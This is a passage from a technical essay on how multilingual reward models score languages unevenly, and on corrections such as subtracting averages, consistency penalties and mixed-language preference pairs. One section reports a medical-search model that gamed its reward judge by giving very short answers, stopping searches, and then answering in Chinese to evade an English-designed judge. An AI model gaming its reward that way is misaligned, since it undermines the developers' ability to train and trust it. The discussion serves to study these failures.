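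They did not test whether the evaluator's scores are comparable across languages. There is some reason to expect that they are, because the training loss compares each estimate with a label of right or wrong. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, it therefore penalises an evaluator that scores answers in one language too high overall.

But the training data may have introduced an offset of its own. It contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each language, whereas Aya Expanse solves 77% of these problems in English and 20% in Thai. If an evaluator fitted the balanced data perfectly, its scores would not reflect that difference. If it scored an English and a Thai solution 0.8 each, their true chances of being correct would be about 93% and 50%. The offset matters less if the evaluator can nearly always tell right from wrong, since its scores would then be close to 0 or 1.

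The published results don't show whether such an offset did any harm. When at least one of the eight candidates was correct, the evaluator picked a correct one about 92% of the time across languages and 95% of the time in English. An offset could cause that difference, but so could the larger number of correct solutions in the English pools, which makes a correct one easier to pick.

### Reinforcement learning

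In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. *Think Natively* (2025) gives the formula for the *advantage* of answer i, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

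A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_N)) / std(r_1, …, r_N)

Here r_i is the answer's score, N is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their scores. If all N answers are in one language, an offset shifts every score and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels. Uniform compression also cancels, because if a language's scores have half their proper spread, the numerator and the denominator both halve.

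The offset does not cancel when the group mixes languages. In the four-answer example, the mean is 2 without the offset and 2.75 with it. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs or proportions, gives:

| Answer | Quality | Advantage without offset | Score with offset | Advantage with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
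| A, worse | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.75 |
| B, better | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| B, worse | 1 | −1 | 2.5 | −0.25 |

Training now encourages the better B answer three times as strongly as the best answer in the group. It also discourages the A answer of quality 2 more than the B answer of quality 1.

More generally, if a share p of the group is in language B, the offset adds b(1 − p) to the advantage of each B answer and subtracts bp from that of each A answer. With one B answer among eight, the 1.5-point offset raises that answer's advantage by 1.31 and lowers each of the others by 0.19, so a single stray answer can get a large boost. The offset has no effect if the model never answers in B.

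The offset also has to outweigh any real difference in quality. The B answers in the example are one point worse on average, so an offset of 0.5 would weaken the preference for A without reversing it.

Many reinforcement learning set-ups, including the one that Wu and colleagues used, also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The objective is the average of

r(x, y) − β( log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) )

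where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and the original model give to answer y, and β is the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this has π proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). An offset shared by all answers to a prompt drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. An offset for language B alone multiplies the odds of answering in B by exp(b/β). With b = 1.5 and β = 0.5, that is a factor of about 20. If answers in the two languages were equally good, a model that originally answered in B 1% of the time would end up doing so about 17% of the time.

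### Have models drifted to a favoured language?

Zhou, Resck and colleagues predict that models trained on multilingual reward scores may learn to get higher scores by switching languages. They did not train a model to test this, and there seems to be no published case of a reward model's score gap between languages causing such a switch.

The closest observed case comes from *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5-7B model that searches medical literature and answers questions. Part of the reward came from a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which split each answer into claims and decided whether the retrieved evidence supported them. The model first learned to write very short answers, which contain fewer claims that evidence could contradict. After a length penalty fixed that, it stopped searching. After a bonus for searching and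 limits on searches per question were added, it began answering in Chinese.

Ji and colleagues interpret the switch as a way of evading a judge whose prompt was designed for English. Another part of the reward measured word overlap with reference answers, which should have favoured English. But that overlap was only about 0.19 out of 1 before training, so the model could lose little reward by switching. Adding "Always respond in English" to the prompt stopped the behaviour. This shows that a judge's reward can lead to a change of language, but the evidence comes from a single training run in which the model had already learned two other shortcuts.

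There is much more evidence of drift when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on school mathematics problems in Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from about 83% to 0.3%, and English replaced them. Accuracy rose by 17 points to 70.9%. Some sampled solutions were in English, and GRPO reinforced them because they were correct more often.

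The mechanism is the same as in the worked example, but the cause is different. The English solutions earned more because they were better, not because an evaluator misjudged them. The drift also varied by model and language. The same Llama model kept reasoning in Japanese on Japanese problems, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B kept reasoning in Ukrainian but stopped reasoning in Thai. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of nine base models and 11 training languages, likewise warns that conclusions from a single model or language can mislead.

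Some evidence suggests that reward models can instead work against drift. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted how often models switched between Chinese and English while solving Chinese mathematics problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on correctness, switched on 77.4% of the problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose training included human feedback, switched on 8.8%, compared with 14.8% for its base model. Li and colleagues suggest that human feedback rewards answers in a single language, but the instruct model had also learned from mostly monolingual examples, and the comparison can't separate the two influences. A reward model that marks down mixed text could still favour an answer written wholly in another language.

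Developers often block language changes directly, which may be one reason why nobody has reported drift caused by a reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. If the prompt is entirely in English and the response contains words from another language, the response scores 10 points below the lowest score in the batch. *Magistral* (2025) reports outputs that mixed English, Chinese and Russian in early runs without language constraints. To prevent this, the developers translated a tenth of the training problems and added 0.1 to the reward when a classifier found the same language throughout.

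Rewarding a model for using the target language can create a new shortcut. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) found that a model rewarded only for correctness used the target language just 8.7% of the time, compared with 99.8% with a language reward. But when the model could earn the language reward without solving the problem, incorrect solutions received between 44% and 82% of all the reward. The remedy was to give the language reward only when the solution was correct.

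Keeping every sample in the prompt's language also cancels the evaluator's offset, so a developer can avoid this kind of drift without retraining the evaluator. In the Ukrainian experiment, a language reward preserved the Ukrainian reasoning but lost some of the accuracy gain, because reasoning in English had improved accuracy. But ruling out a language doesn't lower quality if that language scores higher only because of an offset.

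## Correcting averages and penalising score differences

A developer who has to compare scores across languages can leave the evaluator unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. This takes almost no effort, so retraining an evaluator for consistency is worthwhile only if it works better than correction.

### Subtracting each language's average

Zhou, Resck and colleagues tried the simplest correction on their four reward models. They estimated the offset of each language ℓ as

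b(ℓ) = average score in ℓ − average score over all languages

and subtracted b(ℓ) from every score in that language. If Hindi responses average 5 and all responses average 3, every Hindi score drops by 2. Raising the acceptance threshold for Hindi by 2 would have the same effect. Neither step affects within-language accuracy.

The correction removed most of the acceptance-rate gap, shown here in percentage points:

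| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Hard chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

Zhou, Resck and colleagues report an average reduction of 60.9%, which is the mean of the reductions in 16 separate runs, one for each reward model and category. The average gap itself fell by 65%.

They also report that the correction removed 100% of the variance between language averages, but this would happen with any data, because subtracting each group's average always leaves the groups with equal averages. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that one number per language captures those differences perfectly. A real test would estimate the offsets on one set of responses and apply them to another. They don't mention such a split, so the 60.9% may be somewhat optimistic.

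Parallel responses give more accurate estimates of the offsets than unrelated ones. With 100 unrelated responses per language, the estimated average is typically off by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move the acceptance rate at a median threshold by about 4 percentage points. With parallel responses, the error is less than half as large because every language has the same easy and hard items.

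After the correction, language-by-item variation made up 18.8% of the remaining variance in scores, ranging from 10.8% for BTRM-Qwen to 25.3% for Skywork-Gemma. Correcting each language's scores by a single number cannot remove this variation. If scores are normally distributed, then at the 18.8% level about one response in five would still get different verdicts in two languages with the same average and spread, with the threshold at the median score.

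That scatter could explain most of the remaining 11.6-point gap. Each acceptance rate comes from at most 100 responses, and the gap is between the highest and lowest of 23 languages. On the same assumptions, random scatter alone would produce a gap of roughly 10 points, so there may be little systematic difference left at the median. If so, a larger test set would show a smaller gap, but verdicts on individual responses would still differ between languages just as often.

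The median is also where the correction works best. After centring, scores are still more spread out in English than in Persian, so a threshold that accepts the top 5% of English responses would accept only about 1.9% of Persian ones. Dividing by each language's standard deviation would correct this difference in spread, but Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested only centring.

Subtracting averages also assumes that responses are equally good on average in every language. This is nearly true of parallel responses, but it may not be true of a model's own answers. For instance, centring the scores of Aya Expanse's mathematics solutions would hide how much worse the model does in Thai than in English.

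The correction also depends on language identification, which is unreliable on mixed-language text. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues put Hindi content in an English frame, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English. The acceptance rate under the more lenient English threshold was 75% instead of 50%.

Editing the reward model's last layer might avoid that dependence. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts only the linear layer that turns the model's internal representation into a score. It learns how to change the weights, in direction and size, for each superficial attribute, such as length or confidence, then picks the relevant edits for each new dataset. It is an open question whether the same kind of edit would remove a language offset.

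### Translating into English first

If every response is translated into English first, the evaluator reads only one language and can't treat another differently. However, it then scores the translation instead of the original.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, compared this approach with two ways of scoring the untranslated response. They did not use a separate reward model. Instead they started from a Llama 3 model that had learned English preferences through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs directly. Comparing the trained model π with the earlier model π₀ gives an *implicit reward*:

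r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

A response scores well if preference training made it more likely. Yang and colleagues measured how often this reward agreed with GPT-4o about which of two responses was better:

| Text that the model scores | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, original response | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| English prompt, response translated into English | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
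| English prompt, original response | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the English prompt begins with a request to answer only in the target language, so a German response still counts as following instructions. This version matched or beat a reward model trained on human preferences from the Chatbot Arena website, which scored 0.61 to 0.63 outside English.

The accuracy figures are limited evidence for the winning method. Each comes from 100 pairs, so the standard error is about 5 points and the results for translation are statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The selection of pairs also favoured the winning method. Each pair consisted of the responses that method had scored highest and lowest out of ten for the same prompt, so its own margins on the test pairs were large by design.

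A second test avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues used each method to pick preference pairs, then trained the model on that method's pairs for one round. Scoring the original responses with English prompts raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length, by 3.2 to 5.5 points in every language. Scoring the original prompts and responses raised it by 4.1 points in French but barely at all in German. Scoring translations made the model worse in every language except English.

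Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorted the responses. They used a language model to translate, and a better translator might have distorted the responses less. An implicit reward may also be unusually sensitive to translation, since it depends on how likely the model was to produce that exact wording. A trained reward model or judge could behave differently. The study tested rankings within each language, so it doesn't show how much translation narrows the score gap.

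### Penalising the gap on every response

A consistency penalty changes the reward model itself. The simplest version adds a squared score gap to the preference loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) + λ ( r(x_a, y_a) − r(x_b, y_b) )²

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss. In the second part, x_a and y_a are a prompt and response in language a, x_b and y_b are the same prompt and response in language b, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on which response is better, so the parallel texts need no preference labels and can come from a different source than the preference pairs. Neutral pairs serve a similar purpose, but through a label in the preference data.

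In the earlier example, a reward model scored every Hindi response 3 points above its English version, and the preference loss was unaffected. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.9 to the loss for each 3-point gap. Training can remove the penalty by lowering the Hindi scores, raising the English ones or doing both, and the formula doesn't account for which scores are more accurate. A developer who trusts the English scores more can treat them as fixed when computing the penalty's gradient, so that the penalty moves only the Hindi scores.

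How does this differ from subtracting averages? Let d be the score gap for one response. For any set of responses,

mean(d²) = mean(d)² + var(d)

The first term on the right is the squared language offset. The second is the variance of the gaps, which comes from language-by-item variation. If four Hindi responses score 2, 1, 3 and 2 points higher than their English versions, the mean squared gap is (4 + 1 + 9 + 4)/4 = 4.5. The average gap is 2, and its square accounts for 4 of the 4.5. Subtracting 2 from every Hindi score leaves gaps of 0, −1, 1 and 0, with a mean square of 0.5. Removing the remaining 0.5 requires changing how the reward model scores particular responses.

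A developer could also penalise only the offset by averaging the gaps in a training batch before squaring them. This would have much the same effect as subtracting the offset, but the reward model wouldn't need a language label to score a new response.

In the reward models that Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested, the offset makes up a much smaller share of the average squared gap between two languages than in this example. The share, calculated from their figures for the variance explained by language and for language-by-item variation, is about 41% for Skywork-LLaMA, 25% for BTRM-Qwen, 10% for URM-LLaMA and 8% for Skywork-Gemma. It would be higher for two languages with very different averages, such as English and Greek. Subtracting the offset can therefore remove most of the gap in acceptance rates but leave most of the squared gap, because score differences in opposite directions cancel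 out in an acceptance rate but not in a sum of squares.

Penalising the score difference on every response can reduce many differences that subtracting averages cannot. But most of the penalty's effect would fall on differences specific to individual responses, and some of those may reflect real differences in quality between the two language versions.

### Smaller gaps without better scores

A reward model that gives every response the same score has a penalty of zero, but the preference loss prevents this. As long as the model can rank pairs correctly more often than not, introducing small gaps between scores lowers the preference loss by more than it raises the penalty, because the square of a small gap is much smaller than the gap itself.

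The preference loss does not prevent shrinking, however. Suppose the model in the Hindi example can only multiply all its scores by the same factor, and λ = 1:

| Factor | Margin | Gap | Preference loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.20 | 9.00 | 9.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
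| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The total is lowest when the scores are about a twenty-fifth of their original size. This reduces the gap from 3 to 0.12, but the gap is still twice the margin, and the worse Hindi response still outscores the better English one.

A real reward model could instead remove a pure offset without reducing any margin, which would bring the total down to 0.20. Shrinking is a greater risk when gaps vary from response to response and the model cannot easily close them.

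Shrinking all the scores would not help in most uses. A filter with its threshold at the median would pass the same responses, because the threshold shrinks with the scores. Best-of-n sampling would pick the same responses, and the advantages in GRPO would not change. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, halving every score has the same effect as doubling that penalty. The model would drift less towards a favoured language, but it would also learn less from real differences in quality.

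Dividing the mean squared gap by the variance of scores within a language removes the incentive to shrink scores, because the ratio doesn't change when all scores shrink by the same factor. A developer can use this ratio as the penalty, or to check a model trained with the undivided gap as its penalty. But if the training code treats the variance as a fixed number at each step, shrinking the scores still lowers the ratio penalty at that step.

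The preference loss is still necessary even with a normalised gap. A reward model that scored responses by their number of paragraphs would rank them badly. But its scores could be widely spread with almost no gap between languages, since translation usually preserves paragraphs.

The same problem can affect measurements of consistency. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared reward models' scores for responses in the prompt's language with their scores for translations of those responses. It converted each gap Δ to a consistency score e^(−c|Δ|), where the constant c sets how fast the score falls. With c = 1, a gap of 3 gives a consistency of 0.05. If all the model's scores were ten times smaller, the gap would be 0.3 and the consistency would be 0.74. The paper reports that better reward models were generally more consistent, but this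 comparison is fair only if the models' scores are on a common scale.

### A test on English paraphrases

The closest experiment with a squared penalty on reward scores used paraphrases instead of translations. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, first showed how fragile reward models are in English. They altered the prompts and responses in RewardBench, the English benchmark behind M-RewardBench, in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. For example, they added quotation marks and typing errors, renamed variables in code, and put text before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Some changes pushed leading reward models' accuracy below chance. In the mathematics problems, correct and incorrect solutions always presented their final answers in different formats, and swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

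They then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase, by minimising the average of

( r(x, y) − s )² + α ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

Here s is a rating of response y, ỹ is a paraphrase written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and α is 10. The ratings came from HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations. Only the responses were paraphrased; in early trials, paraphrasing the prompts worked less well.

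The first term is a regression loss instead of a Bradley-Terry loss, so it ties the scores to a fixed scale. It therefore penalises shrinking the scores more, but shrinking can still lower the total loss. If the squared gap between paraphrases' scores were a tenth of the variance in ratings, for example, halving the spread of the scores would lower the total loss at an α of 10. However, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues mainly measured ranking accuracy, which uniform shrinking cannot change.

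They compared this reward model with one trained only on the original ratings and with one that also saw the paraphrases as extra training examples, each with the original's rating. For an original score p and a paraphrase score q, the loss of that last model can be rewritten:

(p − s)² + (q − s)² = 2( (p + q)/2 − s )² + ½(p − q)²

Training both versions on the same rating therefore already applies a consistency penalty, with a weight of ½, so the experiment largely compares a weak penalty with a strong one. With a Bradley-Terry loss, however, adding Hindi translations of English preference pairs would not reduce an offset between English and Hindi scores.

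The table gives accuracy in percent on the original benchmark, followed by accuracy on the altered versions:

| Category | Ratings only | Paraphrases as extra data | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

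Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues emphasise the drop in accuracy from the original benchmark to the altered versions. The penalty roughly halved this drop for hard chat, from 16.6 points to 8.7, but partly by lowering accuracy on the original benchmark, which fell in all four categories, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On the altered versions, the penalty raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points in three categories and lowered it by about 2 points in safety. The researchers suggest that safety did worse because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples, though they acknowledge that it has no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, and reasoning improved.

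Whether this is a good trade depends on which accuracy better predicts performance in practice. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues favour the altered benchmark because reward models may have overfitted to the original. The result for the swapped answer formats supports them. But some of the alterations, such as encoding the prompt in a simple cipher, are rare in real use.

The penalty also helped with changes the model had not seen in training, sometimes more than it helped with paraphrases. On hard chat, the accuracy drop caused by paraphrasing shrank only from 6.6 points to 6.4, while the drop caused by all other changes shrank from 17.1 to 8.9. On reasoning, the drop from paraphrasing grew slightly, while the drop from other changes shrank by about 5 points. This suggests that the penalty makes a reward model less sensitive to superficial changes in general.

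The penalised reward model also helped to produce better answers. In one type of test, a language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model chose the best. In another, the language model was fine-tuned on such choices. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, preferred the results to those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of cases. Among responses of nearly equal length, the penalised model won 57% and 58% of the time in the two best-of-64 tests and 52% after fine-tuning. Those samples had only 100 to 250 pairs, so the last figure is consistent with no difference. The judge had also written the paraphrases, and human raters might have judged differently. None of the tests used reinforcement learning, where a model has many more opportunities to exploit errors in the reward.

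The experiment used paraphrases, and two English versions of a response have no language offset between them. It therefore shows only that a penalty can reduce a reward model's sensitivity to wording while keeping most of its ranking ability. The penalty already lowered accuracy for paraphrases, and the loss could be larger for translations, because a translation changes nearly every token and the reward model may handle one of the two languages much less well.

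### From classifiers to reward models

Penalising disagreement between a text and its translation predates today's reward models. In *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to XLM-R, a multilingual model that they trained to classify texts, answer questions and label words. For classification, they added a term to the training loss that grew with the difference between the model's predicted probabilities for an example and for an altered version of it, which could be a translation. They measured this difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and calculated it in both directions, each time holding one prediction fixed while training adjusted the other.

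With translated training data, this term raised the smaller XLM-R model's accuracy from 78.8% to 80.5% at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and from 88.4% to 89.3% at recognising paraphrases. The penalty in *reWordBench*, by contrast, reduced accuracy on unaltered English text. The difference may be because Zheng and colleagues tested mostly on languages other than English, where the model had more room to improve by matching its English predictions.

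Classifiers are also an easier case. Their probabilities must add up to 1 and each text is labelled with the right answer, so they have no equivalent of the free constant in Bradley-Terry scores. Zheng and colleagues' results are encouraging for ranking, but they don't show what would happen to an offset that doesn't affect the main training loss.

More recent work applies consistency training to the models that write answers, rather than to the reward models that score them. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, trained models to respond alike to equivalent prompts in 26 languages. Their objective penalises moving away from a fixed reference model, which discourages the trained model from becoming consistent by giving the same empty answer to everything. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*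 (2026) uses reinforcement learning to bring the distribution of a model's final answers in each language closer to the distribution pooled over all languages.

No one appears to have published a reinforcement learning experiment that uses a reward model trained with the squared penalty on parallel responses. Such an experiment would need a comparison with the same reward model after subtracting each language's average. Otherwise, a smaller score gap could come entirely from removing the offset, which subtraction does without retraining.

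## Equal labels, mixed-language pairs and matched margins

Reward models already learn from pairs of responses, so a developer can use the pairs to train for consistency instead of adding a squared penalty. The developer can label two parallel responses as equally good, or pair a better response in one language with a worse one in another. A third method is to require the margin between better and worse responses to be the same in both languages. The fullest test of the first two methods used a rater of web documents, and the test of matched margins used models that answer questions, so it's uncertain how well either result carries over to reward models.

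### The loss on a neutral pair

A *neutral pair* is two parallel responses given to the evaluator with the label "equally good". Let d be the score gap between them, Hindi minus English. The Bradley-Terry loss would be −log σ(d) if the label favoured the Hindi version and −log σ(−d) if it favoured the English one. A neutral pair adds the two together. Since −log σ(d) = log(1 + e^(−d)), the sum simplifies:

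loss = −log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

= log(1 + e^(−d)) + log(1 + e^d)

= log(2 + e^d + e^(−d))

= log( (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2))² )

= 2 log( 2 cosh(d/2) )

Here cosh z is the hyperbolic cosine, (e^z + e^(−z))/2. The loss is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39. When d is near zero, the loss exceeds this minimum by about d²/4, and when the gap is large, it is close to |d|. Its slope is tanh(d/2), which stays between −1 and 1.

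| Score gap d | Neutral-pair loss | Rise above minimum | Slope | Squared penalty d²/4 | Slope of squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.396 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4.036 | 2.650 | 0.96 | 4.000 | 2.00 |

For small gaps, a neutral pair is therefore equivalent to a squared penalty. The two differ when a few gaps are very large, for example because of a mistranslation. Suppose nine Hindi responses score the same as their English versions, a tenth is mistranslated and scores 10 points higher, and training can only shift all the Hindi scores together. The squared penalty is lowest when they all drop by 1 point, the average gap. The neutral-pair loss is lowest when they drop by 0.22, so the bad translation changes the other nine scores much less.

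Shrinking a model's scores lowers the neutral-pair loss, just as it lowers the squared penalty. In the earlier Hindi example, a model that could only rescale its scores would shrink them to about 28% of their original size if the neutral-pair loss had a weight of ½.

### Mixed-language pairs

A *mixed-language pair* is a better and a worse response written in different languages and used as one preference example. Suppose the margin is m when both responses are in the same language, and Hindi adds an offset b to every score. If the better response is in Hindi, the margin becomes m + b. If the better response is in English, it becomes m − b. With one pair of each kind, the loss is

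−log σ(m + b) − log σ(m − b)

and its slope with respect to b is σ(b − m) − σ(−b − m). That slope is positive when b is above zero and negative when b is below it, so the loss is lowest at b = 0 for any margin. In the Hindi example, m is 1.5 and b is 3. The pair with the better response in Hindi has a margin of 4.5 and a loss of 0.01, and the reverse pair has a margin of −1.5 and a loss of 1.70. Removing the offset gives both pairs a loss of 0.20 and lowers the average from 0.86 to 0.20.

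Unlike a neutral pair, a mixed-language pair also trains the model to judge quality, because a wider margin still lowers the loss after the offset is gone. When m is zero, the formula reduces to the neutral-pair loss. The pair corrects an offset most strongly when m is small. For a small b, the slope is about 0.50b when m is 0, 0.30b when m is 1.5, and only 0.04b when m is 4, so a pair with an obvious winner has almost no effect on the offset.

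The correction depends on having pairs in both directions. If the better response is always in Hindi, a model can lower the loss by raising all its Hindi scores, whatever the responses contain. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) describes a baseline training method that always marks the target-language response as preferred and the English one as rejected. The aim is to make a model answer in the user's language, which is sensible for a model that writes answers, but the same pairs would teach a reward model to give English responses lower scores.

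If a Hindi and an English response share an English prompt, the Hindi response may lose because it is in the wrong language. *CroCo* (2026) compared prompt languages when training a model to answer questions in seven languages. Prompts in the rejected response's language gave worse results than prompts in the preferred response's language in six of the seven, by up to 4.7 points in French. In Italian they gave better results, by 7.3 points, but that figure comes from only four evaluation sets. Prompts in a random language gave worse results than prompts in the preferred response's language in five.

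A reward model gives a developer more room here, because it scores each response separately. The margin can be

r(x in Hindi, better y in Hindi) − r(x in English, worse y in English)

so that each response answers a prompt in its own language. Pairs like these would still correct the offset between Hindi and English conversations without penalising either response for its language. There seems to be no published test of them on a reward model.

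### MuRating, a rater of web documents

This difficulty doesn't arise with web documents, because they have no prompts. In *MuRating*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score documents in English and 17 other languages, to select the best ones for pretraining a language model. Like most reward models, their rater is trained with a Bradley-Terry loss, but it scores a document's general quality, with an emphasis on educational value, rather than how well a response answers a request.

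The labels came from four existing English raters, which voted on 300,000 pairs of English documents. One of them, GPT-4o, compared each pair 20 times, in both orders, and chose the excerpt with more educational value. The other three scored each document separately, and the document with the higher score got that rater's vote. The training label is the share of votes a document received, so a label of 0.75 means the document has a 75% chance of being the better one.

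GPT-4o then translated documents into the 17 other languages, and Chen and colleagues carried the English labels over:

| Kind of pair | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| English | 300,000 | Share of votes |
| Both documents translated into the same language | 150,000 | Copied from English |
| Mixed-language | 150,000 | Copied from English |
| Neutral | 75,000 | Equally good |

The total loss is the preference loss plus λ times the neutral-pair loss, with λ set to 0.5. At this weight, a neutral pair has the same loss as an ordinary preference pair with a label of 0.5.

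Chen and colleagues dropped preference pairs on which the votes were split more evenly than 75 to 25. This probably gave the rater cleaner labels, but it also removed the close pairs, which correct an offset most strongly. The neutral pairs make up for some of that loss. Choosing languages at random should also have put the better document in either language about equally often. If spread evenly, 150,000 mixed-language pairs would give about 1,100 for each combination of two languages.

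In the paper's notation, each document in a mixed-language or neutral pair is in one of the 17 target languages, which do not include English. If the notation is exact, these pairs align scores across the target languages but not with English. An English offset could then remain after training, just as a Hindi offset can remain after training on same-language pairs. One advantage is that both documents are translations, so the rater isn't trained to treat an original and a translation as equal.

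The finished rater is a fine-tuned version of BGE-M3, a multilingual text encoder. It agreed with the labels on 90.7% of held-out pairs, and on 93.1% when Chen and colleagues counted only pairs with a clearer majority.

To test consistency, they scored 10,000 parallel documents with this rater and with one trained without the neutral and mixed-language pairs. Plotting a perfectly consistent rater's scores in one language against its scores in another would give a line with a slope of 1 and no error. The rater trained with the extra pairs had a lower mean squared error and slopes closer to 1.

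This is the most direct evidence that such pairs can bring scores closer together across languages. The comparison added both kinds of pair at once, so it can't separate their effects. The two measures also don't rule out uniform shrinking, which would lower the squared error without changing the slope. A comparison with the old rater, after subtracting each language's average from its scores, would also have shown how much of the improvement needed retraining.

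The rankings hardly changed. On 10,000 documents in nine languages, the two raters' scores were strongly rank-correlated, and their top tenths overlapped by 92%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the extra pairs mainly align the score levels without changing which documents rank highest, which is the expected effect of removing a language offset.

### Better pretraining data, but probably for other reasons

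Chen and colleagues also pretrained language models on the documents that different raters selected. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and read 200 billion tokens of English and about 300 billion tokens from the other languages. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks:

| How the multilingual documents were selected | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random, with 50% more data | 48.00 |
| QuRater-M | 48.65 |
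| MuRating, labelling documents after translation into English | 49.47 |
| MuRating, labelling English documents and translating them | 50.43 |

QuRater-M is a rater trained on GPT-4o's direct comparisons of 300,000 multilingual pairs. The main version of MuRating beat it by 1.78 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the lead was 1.07 points across 12 benchmarks, although only 16.5% of that model's training data was multilingual.

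More consistent scores across languages are unlikely to explain much of this lead. Chen and colleagues took the top 10% of text within each language, so a language offset would not have changed which text they selected. The extra pairs could have helped only by improving the ranking within a language, and the 92% overlap limits how much they could have done so.

A better explanation is that MuRating combines four raters instead of relying on GPT-4o, which could account for the whole multilingual gain. A version trained only on English pairs, with no translations or cross-language pairs, led the English QuRater by 51.23 to 48.33 on 12 benchmarks, a larger lead than the multilingual one. More than a third of the multilingual gain also comes from a single test of factual knowledge, BMLAMA, where MuRating led by 7.1 points. Crediting the extra pairs would require pretraining another model on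 documents selected by a rater trained without them.

The table also compares two directions of translation. In one, raters label English originals and the new rater learns from translations of them. In the other, raters label GPT-4o's English translations of multilingual documents, and the new rater learns from the untranslated documents. The first did better on 10 of the 11 benchmarks, even though the second trains the new rater on the kind of text it will later have to score.

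Chen and colleagues conclude that translating out of English transfers the raters' judgment more efficiently. I put less weight on this result because they describe using cross-language pairs only in that version, so the versions may differ in more than the direction of translation. Half of the 0.96-point lead also comes from two benchmarks. The comparison does suggest that a rater can learn from translated documents and still select useful native ones.

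### Did the labels survive translation?

Copying a label from English assumes that the better document is still better after translation. Chen and colleagues checked the translations by asking one expert per language to rate 50 of them on a five-point scale. Most languages averaged above 4, the score for translations that are generally accurate with slight errors. Japanese and Thai averaged above 3.5, and a score of 3 allows significant errors, such as mistranslated key terms.

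Only one expert rated each language, so a low average could reflect a strict rater or a poor translation. The check also measured whether each translation was faithful, not whether translation preserved the ranking of two documents. That ranking can survive many translation errors if one document is much better than the other, but a neutral label assumes that the two versions are equally good.

In another check, Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-8B, a weaker translator, and trained a second rater on its translations. The two raters ranked web documents similarly. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.86 for Arabic and 0.90 for German, and the linear correlation was 0.98 or higher in both. But adding 2 points to all of one rater's Arabic scores would change neither correlation. The check supports using weaker translations for ranking, but doesn't show whether they produce the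 same score levels.

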